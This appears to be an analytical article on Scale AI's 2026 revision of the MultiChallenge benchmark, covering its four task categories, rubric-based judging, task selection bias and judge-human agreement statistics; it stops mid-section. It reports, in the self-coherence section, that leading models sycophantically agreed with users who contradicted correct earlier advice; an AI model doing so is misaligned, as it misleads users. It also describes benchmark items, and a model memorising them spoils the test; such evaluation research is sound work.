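# Scale AI's 2026 update of MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation

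## What MultiChallenge tests and what Scale AI changed

MultiChallenge tests how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, handle conversations of several turns. Scale AI, an American data company, published it in January 2025. The test's public ranking page, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, carries a note dated 3 February 2026 listing two changes, a new judge (the language model that decides whether an answer passes) and new evaluation questions for 54 tasks. Gupta and Siegel (2026) explained the changes in *MultiChallenge Update*, a company blog post of 23 March, and presented the updated test as more reliable.

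Scale AI lists three changes. First, it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Second, Scale AI's staff reviewed every task and revised 54, about a fifth of the original 273. In some they tightened the yes-or-no question the judge answers, and they removed edge cases in which several answers could plausibly count as right. Third, Scale AI ran the latest models on the updated version and published a new ranking, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first. The new ranking follows from the other two changes and doesn't itself make the test more reliable, so Scale AI's claim about reliability depends on the new judge and the 54 revised tasks.

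Scale AI was already showing the new scores in February, well before the post appeared. The scores appeared in *MultiChallenge*, the same ranking at an older web address, beside the same two-line note.

Gupta and Siegel support the claim with one figure, a rise of over five percentage points in how often the judge agrees with human raters, compared with the previous set-up. They add that the revisions "do not alter the fundamental difficulty of the benchmark". Scores could still change. If a vague question had led the judge to fail good answers (a false fail) or pass bad ones (a false pass), fixing the question would move the scores, even though the conversation would be as hard for a model as before. Scores alone therefore cannot show whether the statement is true. The closest thing to a direct check would be to run one model through both versions and have people grade the answers wherever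 the verdicts differ. Gupta and Siegel report no such check.

### The test and its maker

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can use it to compare models. Developers often quote the scores when they launch a model. In most benchmarks, each question is a single message that contains everything the model needs.

In a conversation, people expect a rule or fact from their first message to still hold in the fifth, without having to repeat it. The model can read the whole exchange, but it has to work out which parts bear on the latest message and then act on them. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues say this requires following instructions, attending to the right parts of the context, and reasoning about them, all at once. They built MultiChallenge because the best models already had near-perfect scores on MT-Bench, a popular older test of conversation. None of the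 leading models they tried reached 50% on MultiChallenge.

Scale AI plotted model performance against the number of turns in a conversation and found no visible trend, which suggests that length is not what makes MultiChallenge difficult. The conversations are also short relative to current models' context windows, so a low score does not mean that a model ran out of context.

Scale AI was founded in 2016 and grew in San Francisco by labelling data, which involves having people tag, write and grade the examples from which models learn. In June 2025 Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described it as best known for labelling data for all the major AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. That month Meta bought 49% of the company, without voting rights, for $14.3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Scale AI said it would remain independent, but its founder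 and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta. Since then the company has been moving towards software for businesses, and it appointed a former Google Cloud executive to lead it from August 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*. It still runs its benchmarks, and in October 2026 Scale Labs was adding new models to the MultiChallenge ranking.

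Scale AI ranks models from companies that have been its customers and from a company that owns nearly half of it. Evidence that outsiders can check is therefore worth more here than Scale AI's own assurance, though these ties do not show that the ranking is biased.

### The four categories

A task in MultiChallenge is one test item: a fixed conversation history that ends in a user message, which the tested model must answer. Each task belongs to one of four categories, and each category stands for a kind of difficulty that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues considered common in real use. (Scale AI also calls the categories "axes".)

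Instruction retention means keeping to an instruction that the user gave in the first turn. In the paper's example, the user is organising a film festival for children and tells the model never to recommend a film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. In the last message, the user asks for historical films that show diverse cultures and periods, without mentioning ratings. Many well-known historical films are rated 15, so a model that considers only this message will quite likely break the rule. To keep such tasks fair, the user must state at the start that the instruction covers the entire conversation, and must not contradict it later. Some instructions concern format instead of content, such as a set number of sentences.

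Inference memory tests whether a model uses a detail from earlier in the conversation when the final request depends on it but doesn't mention it. In one example, a user wants an Italian restaurant for dinner with his or her girlfriend and mentions in passing that she has a nut allergy. At the end of the conversation, the user asks for some desserts to make for her at home, with all the ingredients listed. A good answer leaves out nuts. The final message never asks for the detail directly, because a question such as whether the girlfriend has an allergy would only test whether the model can find a sentence, not whether it connects the allergy with the dessert request unprompted.

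Reliable version editing tests whether a model can help revise a text or plan over several turns, including going back to an earlier version. In the example, the user changes a workshop schedule several times and then refers to "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The model has to identify that version, reproduce it without making anything up, and apply the new change. Failing at any one of these can make the schedule useless. Gupta and Siegel report that models score lowest in this category.

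The last category, self-coherence, tests whether a model stays consistent with its earlier answers when a user contradicts them. In one example, a model has explained how to set up an e-reader, including registering the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. At the end, the user says the Wi-Fi is working and asks whether choosing a book is the only step left. The user has skipped the registration, but most of the leading models that the authors tried agreed anyway. Researchers call this sycophancy, and the authors worry that people will stop trusting a model that drops its own advice as soon as a user contradicts it.

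That category is somewhat awkward, because consistency is only good if the earlier answer was right, and a model should correct itself after a fair objection. The authors ask for "reasonable" coherence, and their criteria exclude contradictions that a user produces by manipulation, which leaves a good deal to the task writer's judgement.

A second example of self-coherence, in the paper's appendix, is flawed. A model correctly gives the distance from the Earth to the Moon as about 384,400 kilometres. Asked later how far light travels from the Earth to the Moon in one second, it answers 300,000 kilometres. The paper counts this as a contradiction, but light does travel about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so the answer is correct as the question is worded and doesn't conflict with the earlier one. The example was part of the guidance for generating conversations and was not itself a task,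 so it does not prove that any task has the same flaw. Still, a review of the tasks ought to catch errors of this kind.

The tested model receives each conversation history ready-made instead of taking part in the conversation. One of six models from 2024 originally wrote the assistant's side, and people later made edits. This hardly matters for the film festival example, since the user's rule is the same whoever was answering. It matters more for self-coherence and reliable version editing, where the earlier answers a model must stand by, or the drafts it must revise, are usually another model's work presented as its own. A model might be more or less consistent with text it would have written itself, and MultiChallenge can't show which.

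The original version had 273 of these conversations. They average five turns and about 1,232 words, and none exceeds ten turns. The categories differ a lot in size, which affects the scoring.

| Category | Tasks in the original version | One task's weight in the category score (points) | One task's weight in the category average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 113 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
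| Instruction retention | 69 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Reliable version editing | 41 | 2.4 | 0.61 |

### From an answer to a score

In the nut allergy task, the tested model receives the conversation up to the request for desserts and writes one answer, such as three recipes with their ingredients. The conversation ends there, so the user cannot object and the model cannot correct a mistake.

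The judge then gets the three recipes and a yes-or-no rubric question that a person wrote for this one task: "does any of the dessert recipes suggested in this response contain any nuts?" It does not get the conversation, so it has no information about Chicago, the girlfriend or the allergy. It doesn't need any, because the person who wrote the question has already done the reasoning that the task demands of the tested model. The judge only has to check the recipes for nuts.

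The authors first tried giving a judge model the full conversation and the category's pass and fail criteria, but its verdicts mostly disagreed with those of human raters. They suggest this may be because a model that fails more than half of these tasks itself cannot reliably grade others on them. With rubric questions, agreement with the human raters was high.

The judge's reply becomes a verdict of pass or fail that depends only on the question it was given. If the question is whether the recipes are free of nuts, an answer with three excellent recipes fails if one of them contains an almond. An answer with three terrible recipes passes if none contains nuts, and so, if the question is read literally, does an answer that declines to give any recipes. A machine can answer such a narrow question dependably, but the verdict then depends heavily on how the question is worded.

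Sirdeshmukh and colleagues state that a "yes" from the judge means the answer has passed, but under that rule a walnut cake passes the question about nuts and a fruit salad fails. A reader who follows the rule as printed therefore gets the verdict backwards in the one example they use to explain their method. Presumably the scoring allows for an expected answer of "no" on this task, or the judge receives a question worded the other way round.

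The verdicts add up simply. A model's score in a category is the percentage of that category's tasks that it passes. The headline figure in the paper is the category average, the plain mean of the four category scores:

category average = (instruction retention + inference memory + reliable version editing + self-coherence) ÷ 4

When people graded the answers, for instance, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.57 for instruction retention, 37.29 for inference memory, 24.39 for reliable version editing and 45.45 for self-coherence. The sum is 165.70, and a quarter of that is 41.42, the best result in the original paper. (The running text puts the same model at 38.3, which does not fit the paper's own table.)

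Each of the four categories counts for a quarter of the score regardless of its size, so a task in a small category counts for more than one in a large category. One changed verdict in reliable version editing moves the average across the four categories by 0.61 points, and one in inference memory moves it by 0.22. The effect of the update therefore depends partly on which categories contain the 54 revised tasks. Ten corrected verdicts could shift a model's score by about six points if they were all in reliable version editing, or by about two if they were all in inference memory.

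The human-graded percentages in the paper do not fit the category sizes it lists. They do fit sizes of 118, 70, 44 and 41, which also add up to 273. About six tasks, most of them from inference memory, seem to have been moved to self-coherence after people graded the answers. On these counts, GPT-4o passed 29 of 273 tasks, or 10.6%, compared with a category average of 12.5%. The six models rank in the same order by overall pass rate and by category average, but some models are less than two points apart, so the choice of method could decide their order.

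### Reliability and validity

For the update, a judge is reliable if it would give the same answer the same verdict again, and that verdict is correct. A judge that passed every answer would be consistent but useless. MultiChallenge relies on human raters for the correct verdict, which works as long as they agree with each other. Raters will agree that a cake with walnuts contains nuts, but they may disagree about a cake with coconut. When they disagree, the question is at fault, and no judge can fix it. The two main changes therefore complement each other. A better judge makes fewer mistakes on clear questions, and better questions leave fewer cases where the correct verdict is unclear.

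Scores can also vary because a model does not necessarily write the same answer twice. In the original paper, GPT-4o ran at a temperature of zero, which suppresses most of the random variation in a model's answers, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview ran at 1.0, which leaves plenty. Two runs of such a model can produce different answers and receive different verdicts, both of them correct. Changing the judge does not remove this variation. The remedy is to run the test several times and report the spread of scores.

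Validity is whether the score reflects how a model does in real conversations, and even a highly reliable test can lack it. Much of the text in MultiChallenge began as machine-written conversation, and the test includes only tasks that at least three of six models from 2024 had failed. It also leaves out tasks whose rubric questions were too hard for a judge to answer, which Scale Labs concedes may limit how difficult the test can be. Models are given conversation histories they didn't produce, and only a single final answer is graded. For these reasons, it is unclear how much someone planning a dinner or a workshop would notice a gap of several points between models. They might notice it, since the four difficulties tested are familiar ones. Agreement between a judge and human raters doesn't settle the question, because the raters are grading the same answers to the same tasks.

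The update is almost entirely about reliability, and Gupta and Siegel present it that way. The one exception is in the February note, which lists "clearer axis alignment" as a purpose of the new questions, alongside better judge accuracy. If a question filed under self-coherence really tested whether a model had remembered a detail about the user, the self-coherence score would measure the wrong thing even if the judge answered the question correctly every time. Correcting such a question makes the category scores more valid measures of the skills they are named after, but it doesn't make the test more like real conversation.

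## How the tasks were made, and the review that revised 54 of them

In 2026, Scale AI revised 54 tasks that an editor and two layers of reviewers had approved before the company published the original version. The way Scale AI made the tasks probably explains part of why they still needed revision. Language models drafted conversations meant to make other language models fail, and people kept the drafts that succeeded. This method collects hard tasks quickly, but it also tends to collect badly worded ones.

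### From a topic to a finished task

Every draft began with a topic, a persona and a description of one category. Each category had a long list of topics, which for inference memory includes dietary restrictions, gift preferences and project deadlines. The persona, a short sketch of an imaginary user, came from a public collection called PersonaHub. The category description explained what counts as a pass or a failure and gave examples of failures.

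Three language-model agents then produced the conversation. A planner wrote a strategy, which Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call a blueprint. A user agent turned the blueprint into messages that read like an ordinary user's. A responder played the assistant. For each draft, the system picked the responder at random from six leading models of 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After each exchange, the planner read the conversation and looked for the kind of failure the category describes. If it found one, the conversation ended and went to human editors. Otherwise, the planner changed its strategy and the conversation continued. The system discarded any conversation that reached the turn limit without a failure.

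In one blueprint from the paper's appendix, the user is a travel blogger whose favourite restaurant in Marseille has closed. The blogger asks for a reminder to write a post about it on the day of a planned visit, talks about other things for several turns, and then asks to change the reminder without repeating any details. The responder handled the opening well, so the planner made the rest harder by adding a market visit, a possible cooking class and a second reminder for the same date. It also changed the last request, so that the blogger asks to merge the two reminders.

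Scale AI told the planner to consider "vague questions, indirect responses, casual remarks, or subtle contradictions". It told the user agent to keep messages "context-free", so that the responder would have to infer what each message referred to. People do talk like this, and it makes the conversations hard, but it can also leave a conversation with two reasonable answers.

The planner was also told to ignore technicalities and not to count an answer as a failure if it was "99% correct" with a minor slip. The finished test is stricter. In the film festival task, Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended nine films and failed because one of them, *Shakespeare in Love*, has a 15 rating in the UK. The user had said never to recommend such films, so the verdict is right, but a planner following its instructions might well have passed the answer. A finished task can therefore depend on a smaller slip than the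 drafting system was looking for, and the smaller the slip, the more the exact wording of the rubric question matters.

Once a draft contained a failure, trained human annotators checked whether the conversation fitted its category, whether it sounded natural, and whether the models had failed for a fair reason. Scale AI gave them examples of unfair failures for each category. They edited or discarded drafts that fell short. The last step was to write the rubric question. Two layers of reviewers, none of whom had edited the drafts, then checked the result.

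People took an average of 73.6 minutes to finish a task from a machine-written draft, compared with 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch. Over 273 tasks, that is about 335 hours instead of 700. They still spent more than an hour, on average, on a conversation of about 1,200 words, so haste isn't an obvious explanation for the flaws they missed.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also measured how much the editors changed the drafts, using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The drafts and final texts were 74.5% similar on average, so roughly a quarter of the text changed. This is a crude measure of what the editing achieved. Adding the remark about the girlfriend's nut allergy would create an entirely different task but barely lower the similarity, whereas trimming a long list of restaurants would lower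 it a good deal without affecting the task.

### The selection rule and its bias

A task entered MultiChallenge only if at least three of the six models failed it, so their average score could not exceed 50%. The finding that no leading model reached 50% is therefore partly a result of this rule, although a single model could in principle have scored higher. The tasks were much harder than the rule required. By the human-graded scores, the six models passed 23% of the time, so on average between four and five of them failed each task.

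Sirdeshmukh and colleagues concede that the test is "inevitably biased" against these six models, because they chose the tasks from the six models' common failures and did not select for other models' weaknesses.

The paper's tables contain an example that the authors do not discuss. Llama 3.2 3B has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but with GPT-4o as the judge, its category average was 16.85 and the larger model's was 16.5. Of the two, only the larger model was among the six.

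Bias from the selection rule can hardly explain the whole result, though. The small model owed its result to reliable version editing, where it passed 15 of 41 tasks and the large one passed 4. The large model was well ahead in inference memory and self-coherence, as one would expect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six overall, passed 11 version-editing tasks, also fewer than the small Llama. Mixtral 8x22B, another weak model, apparently passed 12. (The score printed in the paper is impossible with 41 tasks, but the model's average implies 12.) Perhaps a poor answer could easily satisfy some of the version-editing questions, for instance by leaving out the part of a schedule where a better model made its mistake. With only 41 tasks, chance may also have contributed. Either way, the questions in this category were worth reviewing.

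None of the six models is among the 25 in Scale Labs' ranking of February 2026, so the direct bias mostly no longer matters, but an indirect one might remain. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues argue that comparisons between later models from the same families and existing open-source models would still be fair. This is true only if the later models did not inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, and a company that builds each model with similar data and methods may well carry some of them over. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models among the six, so any such handicap would affect all three, though not necessarily equally. Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen had no predecessors among the six, so the test might, if anything, understate how far the leading American models are ahead of the Chinese ones.

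### How the rule lets faulty tasks in

A model can fail a task because it answered badly or because the criterion for a good answer was wrong, and the selection rule counts both kinds of failure.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose annotators have 100 drafts, and ten have a faulty criterion that good answers fail. At least three models really do fail 30 of the 90 sound drafts, so those 30 meet the rule. All ten faulty drafts also meet it, because good and bad answers alike fail them. The annotators therefore keep 40 tasks, and the faulty share rises from 10% of the drafts to 25% of the finished tasks.

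By contrast, when a criterion is so loose that bad answers pass, fewer than three of the six models fail the task, and the rule excludes it. The errors left in the original version should therefore have been mainly false fails, and fixing them should have raised scores overall. I infer this from the method; Scale AI has not reported it. The inference is weaker for today's models, because a loose criterion that three of the six models failed in 2024 could still let a bad answer from a newer model pass.

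The human checks were meant to catch faulty tasks and must have caught some, but an annotator who knows the trap in a conversation may miss a second reading that a newcomer would find natural. The paper doesn't say whether annotators counted failures using the finished rubric question or their own sense of the right answer. If both came from the same person, a misunderstanding in one would also have affected the other.

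*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a more recent test of conversation, addresses this problem explicitly. It also selects hard tasks from a larger pool, but its makers first check that the scoring is reliable, and they discard tasks that are hard only because the scoring is noisy or the correct answer is underspecified. Scale AI did something similar in its 2026 review, after MultiChallenge had been published.

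### What the review changed

Gupta and Siegel describe the review briefly and do not explain how Scale AI removed the edge cases, where several answers were defensible. Scale AI could have narrowed the question, rewritten the conversation so that only one answer fits, or deleted the task. The note on Scale Labs' ranking page mentions only updated evaluation questions, which suggests that the conversations did not change. However, Gupta and Siegel name ambiguous "task wording" as one source of the problem, along with the evaluation criteria.

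It matters which of these Scale AI did. In an invented inference-memory task, a user mentions early in a conversation about her new flat that she has stopped eating meat, and at the end she asks for a menu for her birthday dinner. The rubric question is "Is every dish on the menu free of meat?" A lentil curry passes and a roast chicken fails, but grilled salmon is unclear, because some people who give up meat still eat fish and others would be annoyed to see it on the menu. Human raters would split, and a judge's verdict would depend on how it happened to interpret "meat".

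There are at least three ways to repair this task:

- The question could become "Is every dish free of meat, where fish does not count as meat?" Salmon now passes, and the task gets slightly easier.
- The question could become "Is every dish free of meat and fish?" Salmon now fails and the task gets harder. It is also unfair, because the user never ruled out fish.
- The user could say early on that she is a vegetarian, with the question changed to cover fish. Salmon now fails fairly, but the conversation is no longer the one that earlier models answered.

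Each repair removes the ambiguity, so raters would agree more often after any of them, including the unfair one. Agreement can therefore rise even when the task has become worse. Someone has to read the question together with the conversation to tell whether a repair was good.

A repair can also make a task too easy to meet the test's selection rule. If three of the six models had failed the birthday task by suggesting salmon, the first repair would turn those failures into passes, and the task would no longer qualify. Gupta and Siegel do not mention checking the revised tasks against the rule, and the ranking page still lists it as a condition for every task.

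Scale AI had already reduced ambiguity another way in a spoken version of the test. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) replaced the single question used to judge each answer with several small ones, 1,712 for 452 conversations, or nearly four each. An answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. A vague requirement, such as suiting the user's diet, has to be broken into parts that a judge can check separately, so a disputed verdict can be traced to one part. They also kept contrived adversarial prompts out of the self-coherence category, where it is hardest to tell a fair challenge from a trick. The 2026 update of the text version kept one question per task.

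### The question about nuts

Scale Labs' ranking page still shows the question about nuts next to the rule that "yes" means a pass. The two contradict each other, even though the update was meant to correct questions. Neither the page nor the paper mentions a separate record of which answer passes for each task.

Scale AI's scoring must still handle most such cases correctly. If it had reversed a task, the automatic verdict would have been wrong for all six models' answers, assuming the judge answered the question correctly. In inference memory, the judge and the human raters disagreed on about 38 of 708 verdicts, so at most six tasks could have been reversed. The printed rule is probably a careless description, but it could mislead anyone who writes new scoring code from the paper.

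More worryingly, the appendix prints six models' answers to this task with a verdict and a reason for each, and two of the six judgments do not hold up. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a fruit galette with two tablespoons of pistachio paste and passed on the grounds that it "did not include nuts". GPT-4o also passed, but the reason given is that it failed by recommending a pecan pie. The printed answer contains only doughnuts and a berry tart, so the reason may belong to a longer version of the answer or to a different answer.

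Better wording would not have prevented either mistake. Pistachios are nuts however the question is read. If the human raters were the ones who passed the galette, a judge that correctly failed it would have had its agreement score lowered. Two slips in one worked example are too few to estimate an error rate, but the authors chose this example to show how the grading works.

### Errors in other benchmarks

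Scale AI revised a fifth of the benchmark a year after publishing it. Audits of other tests suggest that flaws on this scale are common, although the audits count different things.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to look for flaws in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, after checking the method against human annotations. It found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, word for word online. Every question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke several of the paper's 19 rules for good question writing, which came from education research. A question can break these rules or appear online and still have the correct answer marked. The 54 tasks that Scale AI revised, 19.8% of the total, are not a count of wrong verdicts either, since some may have needed only clearer wording. That share can't be ranked against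 *BenchMarker*'s percentages.

In the audit, writing errors tended to lower models' scores and changed their ranking by more than chance would. That fits the expectation that flaws in MultiChallenge mostly produced false fails, though the audit's questions were multiple-choice, a different format, and nobody had picked them for their rubric questions. The audit also found that earlier repairs of benchmarks fixed the problems they targeted but inadvertently added new ones. Vipul Gupta of Scale AI is an author of both the audit and the MultiChallenge update, so Scale AI had good reason to know of this risk. Gupta and Siegel do not say whether anyone checked the repairs other than the people who wrote them.

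### What 54 tasks can do to a score

How much the revisions could change a model's score depends heavily on which categories the 54 revised tasks belong to. If all 54 were inference-memory tasks and a model went from failing to passing every one, its average across categories would rise by about 12 points. If they were all 41 version-editing tasks and 13 self-coherence tasks, the same change would raise the average by more than 31 points.

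The actual effect will have been less extreme, since many revisions probably changed no verdict for a given model. If the revised tasks were spread evenly over the categories and one in five changed a model's verdict, always from fail to pass, about 11 verdicts would change and the model would gain about four points. In the updated ranking, Gemini 3 Pro is first with 65.67 and GPT-5.1 is second with 63.41, a gap of 2.26 points. For each category, the table shows how many verdicts would have to change in that category alone to close this gap, and how many revised tasks the category would contain if the 54 were spread evenly.

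| Category | Changed verdicts needed to make up 2.26 points | Revised tasks if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable version editing | 4 | 8 |
| Self-coherence | 5 | 10 |
| Instruction retention | 7 | 14 |
| Inference memory | 11 | 22 |

The table shows that in each category, about half of the revised tasks would be enough to change the order of the top models. But the revisions change the order of two models only if they help one more than the other, and a repaired question will often help both. There is no evidence that the revisions decided the order at the top.

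Even if the revisions leave the fundamental difficulty unchanged, as Gupta and Siegel state, a model of the same ability would get the same score only if the corrected false fails and false passes cancelled out. That is unlikely, because the selection rule let in far more opportunities for false fails than for false passes. A rise of a few points from the revisions alone would be unsurprising, and it would make newer models look better than they are when compared with scores from the original version.

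### What Scale AI has not disclosed

Gupta and Siegel do not list the revised tasks, show any question before and after revision, or say how many of the 54 fall into each category. They give no scores for the same answers under the old and new questions. They also do not say how many people did the review, how often the reviewers disagreed, or whether they could see which models had failed a task when deciding if it was flawed. A reviewer who could see this might look first at surprising failures by strong models, and would then mostly find flaws whose correction raises strong models' scores.

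They also do not give the new number of tasks, and the published scores suggest that the category sizes have changed. The best score in reliable version editing is 57.50, which 23 passes out of 40 tasks would give. With the original 41 tasks, a single run can give 56.10 (23 passes) or 58.54 (24 passes), and no average over ten or fewer runs gives 57.50. The best inference-memory score, 81.96, is also impossible with the original 113 tasks in ten or fewer runs.

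Scale AI may have deleted a few tasks as edge cases. It may instead have moved some to another category, which would fit the "clearer axis alignment" in the February note and could leave the total at 273. Or a few answers may have been missing and therefore not counted. We can't tell which explanation is right from two scores.

It is also unclear whether outsiders can obtain the revised questions. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues released the original tasks and scoring code in a public repository, and the ranking page links to an open-source version of the test, with no indication of whether it includes the 54 revisions. If a developer runs the original questions, the score won't be directly comparable with the current ranking, even if Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge in both, because some of the questions differ.

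## Comparisons of the judge with human raters

The most complete evidence that MultiChallenge's scoring works dates from 2025 and concerns GPT-4o, a judge that Scale AI has since replaced. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had people and GPT-4o grade the same answers from six models. With one rubric question per task, their verdicts matched 93.95% of the time. For the new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Scale AI has reported that agreement rose by more than five percentage points but has not published the rate itself.

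### The 2025 study

The six models whose failures had decided which tasks entered the test each answered the 273 tasks, producing 1,638 answers. Human raters saw all six answers to a task at once, without the models' names, and two layers of reviewers then reviewed their work. The authors compared the human verdicts with those of two automatic methods. In one, the judge received the whole conversation and the category's general criteria. In the other, it received a single answer and the rubric question.

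| Category | Agreement, rubric question (%) | Agreement, whole conversation and criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable version editing | 94.85 | 31.82 |
| Inference memory | 94.62 | 37.53 |
| Self-coherence | 94.12 | 31.05 |
| Instruction retention | 92.26 | 44.44 |
| All categories | 93.95 | 37.33 |

The paper's text gives slightly different totals, 93.91% and 36.01%. The category figures for rubric questions also don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,638, so the comparison may have omitted a few answers. Neither discrepancy is large enough to matter.

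A judge that reads the whole conversation can make the same mistake as the model it is grading. On other tests, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. The rubric question largely removes this risk by directing the judge to the possible mistake.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 yes-or-no rubric questions about whether an answer met a requirement. Judges did better when given one question at a time than when given a whole checklist. They also did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

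Some narrow questions are still hard for a judge to answer. To grade the film festival task, it has to know the UK age rating of every film in the answer, and for other tasks it has to count sentences. This may be why the judge agrees with human raters least on instruction retention when it uses rubric questions, although it agreed with them most on that category without the questions.

The paper does not say whether the human raters answered the rubric question or applied the category's criteria to the whole conversation. If they answered the rubric question, the 93.95% agreement shows that GPT-4o answered the questions much as people do. A badly written question could lead both to the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement. If the raters applied the general criteria, the agreement also shows that the questions test what the tasks are meant to test, which is a stronger result.

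### What raw agreement hides

The human raters passed about 382 of the six models' 1,638 answers, or 23%. A judge that failed every answer would therefore have agreed with the raters about 77% of the time, so the actual judge's 93.95% agreement is still good but less striking than it looks.

The whole-conversation method did far worse than this imaginary judge. It agreed with the human raters on 37.33% of answers, so it correctly failed at most that share. Since 77% of answers should have failed, it must have passed at least half of the bad ones.

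Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each passed its usual share of answers at random. Calculating it requires both the judge's pass rate and the raters'. If the judge passed 23% of answers, as the raters did, both would pass the same answer by chance 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3% of the time and both would fail it 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be the sum, 64.6%.

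kappa = (0.9395 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) = 0.83

GPT-4o's published scores as judge support the assumption about the pass rate, since they imply about 381 passes, one fewer than the raters gave. The judge that always outputs "fail" has a kappa of 0, and the whole-conversation method's kappa cannot have exceeded 0.1, whatever its pass rate.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that kappa, like raw agreement, changes with the share of answers that deserve to pass. They recommend looking at good and bad answers separately, which the published figures allow approximately. Agreement of 93.95% leaves about 99 disputed verdicts. Since the judge and the raters passed almost the same number of answers, these must have been split almost evenly, into about 50 false fails and 49 false passes. But there were only 382 good answers and 1,256 bad ones:

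- The judge wrongly failed 50 of 382 good answers, or 13%.
- It wrongly passed 49 of 1,256 bad answers, or 4%.

A judge that was right 94% of the time overall still marked about one good answer in eight as a failure. This had little effect in 2025, when good answers were rare, but it matters much more for recent models because they give more good answers. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70.

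The even split could still fit the expectation that faulty questions mainly caused false fails. If the raters used the same questions as the judge, the faulty ones would have led both to the same wrong verdict, so those errors would not be among the 99 disagreements.

### The claim of five points

Adding five points to 93.95% gives almost 99%. The judge would then disagree with people on about 17 of 1,638 answers, compared with 99 for GPT-4o. That would be remarkable, because people seldom agree with each other that often. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a test of assistants that serve groups, pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.8% of judgments on average, and its judge agreed with the majority on 89.3%. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, people agreed with each other on 79.3% of pass-or-fail questions and with its judge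 on 82.6%. MultiChallenge's questions may be clearer than these, but Sirdeshmukh and colleagues do not report how often their raters agreed with each other.

More plausibly, Scale AI measured the old set-up again on answers from newer models and got a lower figure than in 2025. Agreement would fall somewhat just because more of the answers were good, since GPT-4o made more mistakes on good answers than on bad ones. Suppose it still failed 13% of good answers and passed 4% of bad ones, but 65% of the answers were now good. Its agreement with people would be 0.65 × 87% + 0.35 × 96%, or about 90%. A five-point rise from there would give 95%, which is believable. The old judge may also have become less accurate on newer models' answers, and OpenAI complained in 2025 that GPT-4o often misgraded answers on this test.

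The experiments by Pan and colleagues also suggest that a stronger judge could produce a gain of this size. They sorted disputed verdicts into an easy and a hard set and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on answers that meet the requirement and on answers that do not. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o reached 84.4% on the easy set but only 56.0% on the hard one, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.0%. They did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their reference verdicts for the hard set came from two other language models, and in a sample from both sets, people agreed with the reference verdicts 85% of the time. The results make Scale AI's claim more credible but do not confirm it.

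Gupta and Siegel give neither the old nor the new level of agreement. They also leave out the number of answers, the models that wrote them and the results by category. Scale Labs' ranking page still lists the 2025 figures, 93% and 36%, beside the note announcing the new judge.

The gain is more trustworthy if Scale AI checked more answers. Suppose the new set-up corrected seven verdicts in every hundred and made two correct ones wrong. The gain of five points would have a margin of error of about four points either way with 200 answers, and about 1.4 points with 1,638.

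It is also unclear what produced the gain. The blog post credits the new judge, but it compares the result with the "previous evaluation pipeline", which presumably included the old wording of 54 questions. The February note says that the rewording improved the judge's accuracy on those tasks. For the rewording to explain the whole gain, agreement on the 54 tasks would have had to rise by about 25 points, for instance from 70% to 95%. That would be a large rise, but it is possible for questions that Scale AI considered ambiguous.

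Scale AI could separate the effect of changing the judge from the effect of revising the questions with data it probably has. The review left 219 tasks unchanged, so any difference between GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on the same answers to those tasks is due to the judge. On the 54 revised tasks, Scale AI could run each judge with both the old and the new question. People would have to grade those answers again, since a revised question can change the correct verdict.

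Scale AI did publish most of this for the spoken version of the test. Gosai and colleagues compared six judges with human annotators on 1,712 rubric questions, using answers from two models. Kappa ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for OpenAI's o4-mini, which they chose as the judge. Scale AI lists the sample size and o4-mini's kappa on that test's public ranking page. The same two numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro would make the 2026 claim much easier to assess.

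### How judge errors change a score

Even a small share of wrong verdicts can move a score, by an amount that depends on how good the model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the relation, which in the terms used here is:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

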